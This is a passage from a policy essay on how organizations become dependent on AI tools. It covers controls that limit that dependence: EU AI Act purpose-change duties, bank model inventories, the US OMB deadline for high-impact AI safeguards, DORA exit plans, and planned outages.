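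A customer can still interrupt its own use of the software. If the electricity company had made its planners write the schedule by hand one day a month, twelve schedules a year would have been slightly worse, but someone would have been able to do the job when the last experienced planner retired. Where switching a tool off everywhere would be too dangerous, an organization could test working without it in one office at a time, with the software ready to come back on.

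### New duties when a purpose changes

The EU's AI Act ties some legal duties to a tool's purpose. *Article 25*, as currently published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lists three ways another organization can take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. It can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. A ministry that bought a chatbot to summarize letters and then used it to decide benefit claims would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, and would have to show that the system met the Act's requirements.

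The original provider must then help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. But it does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added fines for breaching the duty to help. That gives providers another reason to put this prohibition in their terms.

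The exclusion is fair to a supplier that never wanted its product used this way, but it can leave the customer with a provider's duties and without the information needed to meet them. That risk would deter a customer whose lawyers check the terms before each new use, but it would do much less to stop a clerk from gradually starting to rely on the chatbot's answers.

There is no evidence yet of how well Article 25 works. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

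The exemption lets dependence grow because it covers a type of system, not individual copies. A supplier that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies to new customers with no additional obligations, so a thousand more organizations could come to rely on the system without triggering a review. Many AI products will lose the exemption when their suppliers update them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses how often such systems change and argues that operators need to anticipate which modifications will bring new obligations.

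### What counts as critical infrastructure

Annex III also has an entry for critical infrastructure, but it covers only AI intended as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software does not qualify just because an organization depends on it. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in 2026 and consulted on them until 23 June. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the organization using the tool must also have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same tool is outside this entry when an organization without that designation uses it.

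The draft examples on the AI Act Service Desk website show how narrow the entry is. They classify AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk because a fault could directly cause a crash, but they exclude AI that forecasts energy demand to optimize a grid because other systems handle the core safety functions. On that reading, the electricity company's forecasting tool would still not be high-risk even after half the region came to depend on it.

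Another of the draft's examples is harder to defend. A tool forecasts grid imbalances, perhaps every 15 minutes, for grid planners and companies that trade electricity. The draft accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead both groups and affect grid stability, which could disrupt the electricity supply. It still classifies the tool as not high-risk because there is no "direct link between the system and potential harm".

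Several examples come close to a test of whether a system can work without the tool. The draft leaves out a traffic analysis tool partly because "traffic systems can function without it." That may be true when a city buys the tool but no longer true seven years later, after the people who planned traffic without it have left. None of the examples includes a date for reassessing this.

The amended law may cover software that becomes critical after approval. A component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whether or not it was designed to prevent harm. Forecasting software might meet that definition once a grid can no longer operate without it. But the Annex III entry depends on the system's intended purpose, so a regulator would have to argue that this purpose had changed as the grid came to depend on the software. The European Commission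 says it may update the examples over time, and it could add a tool that became essential after its approval.

### Inventories and repeat validation in banks

Banks have more experience with rechecking tools after approval. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced rules from 2011, under which banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year. The new guidance lets each bank set the timing based on how it uses the model and how much the model matters. It describes keeping a list of all models, called a *model inventory*, as common industry practice. It also recommends assessing the risk of models together, since several may share data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

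The OCC, another of the regulators, states in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative AI, AI agents and simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The OCC said the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, which may lead to rules for some of what the guidance leaves out.

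Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects more. Its principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank should name a senior manager responsible for model risk, rank its models by importance and complexity, and revalidate the important ones more often. Its inventory should record each model's intended and actual use. Of these rules, this one comes closest to the three-part test, because a reviewer can see the limit on a model's use and any growth in that use in the same record.

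The PRA does not exclude generative AI from its rules, and it asks banks to consider similar controls for important calculations that are not strictly models. The weakness of this approach is that banks fill in the inventory themselves. A validator can compare intended with actual use only if the people using the model report how they use it.

JPMorgan approved the flawed risk model behind the London Whale loss nine months after the 2011 US guidance called for independent validation. The bank had validators, and they saw that staff were copying data by hand. Requiring a review is of limited use if the reviewers don't stop what they object to. The 2026 guidance recommends that reviewers have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", but each bank decides what that requires.

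### An American rule with a deadline

US federal agencies have had a stricter rule since April 2025. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Vought (2025) gave agencies 365 days to put minimum safeguards around high-impact AI and told them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that lacked them. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an assessment of likely effects with an independent review, continued monitoring, operator training, human oversight, and a way for affected people to appeal.

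The rule also requires agencies to plan to reassess a tool after a "significant modification", which includes a significant change in the context, scope or purpose of its use. A tool can therefore need a new assessment even if nobody has altered its code.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when the deadline arrived on 3 April 2026. The news site contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their published inventories:

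| Agency | Change around the deadline | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or ended uses that fell short | Nothing, according to the agency |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the records for 90 deployed uses and took four others out of deployment | Nothing, according to the agency |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short | Independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one use that had been a pilot | Information on appeals for its other two |
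| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | No longer required for those two |
| Homeland Security, Justice and three others | No updated inventory | Unknown |

The deadline led agencies to stop using some tools and Veterans Affairs to complete a great deal of paperwork. FedScoop's account does not describe any of the dropped tools as essential to the agencies' work, so the deadline did not show whether an agency would give up a tool it needed.

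Agencies could also satisfy the rule by reclassifying a tool. The Energy Department may have been right to do this, since an office assistant such as Copilot is seldom the main basis for a decision when staff first get it. But staff may come to rely on it for more. An agency's chief AI officer can review the classification at any time, but reclassifying a tool does not set a date for that review.

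An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must confirm each waiver every year and report it to OMB. FedScoop describes only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that wasn't classified as high-impact, and gives no total for the whole government.

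It is reassuring that there was only one waiver, but agencies had little need for waivers when they could reclassify a tool or miss the deadline. The second ground for a waiver, that enforcing a safeguard would impede critical work, is also a problem in principle because it becomes easier to argue as an agency depends more on the tool. FedRAMP approved GCC High for much the same reason.

The rule has two other large gaps. It exempts pilots of "limited scale and duration" without setting a maximum for either, and it does not cover AI in national security systems, so it could not have limited the military's reliance on Claude.

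### Ways to leave a supplier

An expiry date forces somebody to decide whether to keep using the software. The expiry date in Palantir's NHS contract forced that decision in 2026, but ministers extended the contract because they had no replacement. Expiry dates work better when the organization has already tried a substitute.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical functions, they must also write and test exit plans. A tested plan is much better evidence that a bank can leave a supplier than a clause promising that data will be portable, although a bank can test a plan on paper without moving any work.

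DORA also lets European supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. The criteria include how many important institutions rely on a supplier and how hard it would be to replace. Both measure dependence, which AI companies' capability thresholds leave out. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

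The supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and recommend changes. If it refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or stop using its service. That threat is credible only if the banks can manage without the supplier, and the supervisors designated it partly because the banks might not be able to. Tested exit plans may therefore matter more than the power to give the order.

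Britain's version has been slower to start. Regulators have had rules for critical suppliers since January 2025, but they apply only to companies the Treasury designates, and a year later it had designated none. Neither regime limits how many banks may use one supplier. Oversight could even increase concentration if banks take a designation as a sign that the supplier is safe.

Using several suppliers is the other common remedy. If three copies of a service each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together only a billionth of the time. Treynor and colleagues caution that failures are never fully independent, so the real figure will be "nowhere close" to that, though still much better than with a single copy. For AI models, the benefit also depends on whether a customer's prompts and workflows work with another supplier's model. The Pentagon had other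 suppliers under contract when it dropped Claude, but it still missed its own six-month deadline.

### When limits held

In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended its staff's access to commercial AI tools such as ChatGPT. It had allowed them since 2023 on conditions that included a ban on entering sensitive information. The tools were a convenience, and by 2025 the department had built a similar chatbot that staff could use instead.

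Google also gave up little money when it decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract. The contract was worth about $9 million, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in revenue about every 35 minutes that year. Thousands of employees had signed a protest letter, and resignations might have cost Google more than losing the contract. Google could also let the contract expire instead of breaking it. The limit did not last, and Google signed a new agreement with the Pentagon in 2025.

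Both cases suggest that limits hold when dependence is low. Homeland Security was able to cut off commercial chatbots, but almost a year later it had not published whether its high-impact tools met the minimum safeguards. One of those tools is Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use in the field to identify people by their faces. This is only a hint that the department finds it harder to act on tools its officers rely on, because a partial government shutdown may explain some of the delay, and different officials may have handled the chatbots and the high-impact tools.

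Homeland Security's early ban on entering sensitive information may itself have kept dependence low, because it probably kept chatbots out of much of the department's casework. That would have made the later withdrawal easy. If so, a strict limit is much more useful in the first year than in the fifth.

Limits can hold even when dependence is high. Regulators kept the 737 MAX grounded for about 20 months although airlines badly wanted it back, but only after 346 people had died. Anthropic kept its last two limits on Claude while the Pentagon depended on it, but the work then went to other suppliers. None of these cases shows an organization giving up a tool it badly needed before any disaster and without a substitute. Such cases may exist but have gone unreported, since prevented problems rarely lead to inquiries.

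### Controls that AI companies could borrow

The AI companies' voluntary commitments contain few of these controls:

| Control | What sets it off | Closest voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Planned outage | Too few real failures | None |
| Fresh approval | A changed purpose | Usage policies, which restrict some purposes but rely on customers to notice a change |
| Inventory of actual uses | Every model in use | None that covers customers' uses |
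| Duty to discontinue | Missing safeguards on a fixed date | Safeguards required at capability thresholds, which the company assesses |
| Exit plan | A critical function | Anthropic's 60 days' notice before it retires a model |

Some of these gaps are reasonable. A developer can't keep an inventory of uses it never sees, and a bank can write its own exit plan better than a developer can. But the American rule on high-impact AI has the same if-then form as the companies' frameworks, and its requirements depend on what a tool is used for. A developer could adopt a small version by asking its largest customers once a year which functions would stop without the model, and by requiring a tested substitute before renewing the contracts for those functions.

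Customers would be less willing to accept planned outages, but a developer could make them voluntary. It could offer a discount to customers that run an essential function without the model for one day each quarter and report how much of the work they finished. If a hospital managed only half its usual appointments, it would learn how many staff it needed to keep trained, and the developer would know not to retire the model on 60 days' notice.
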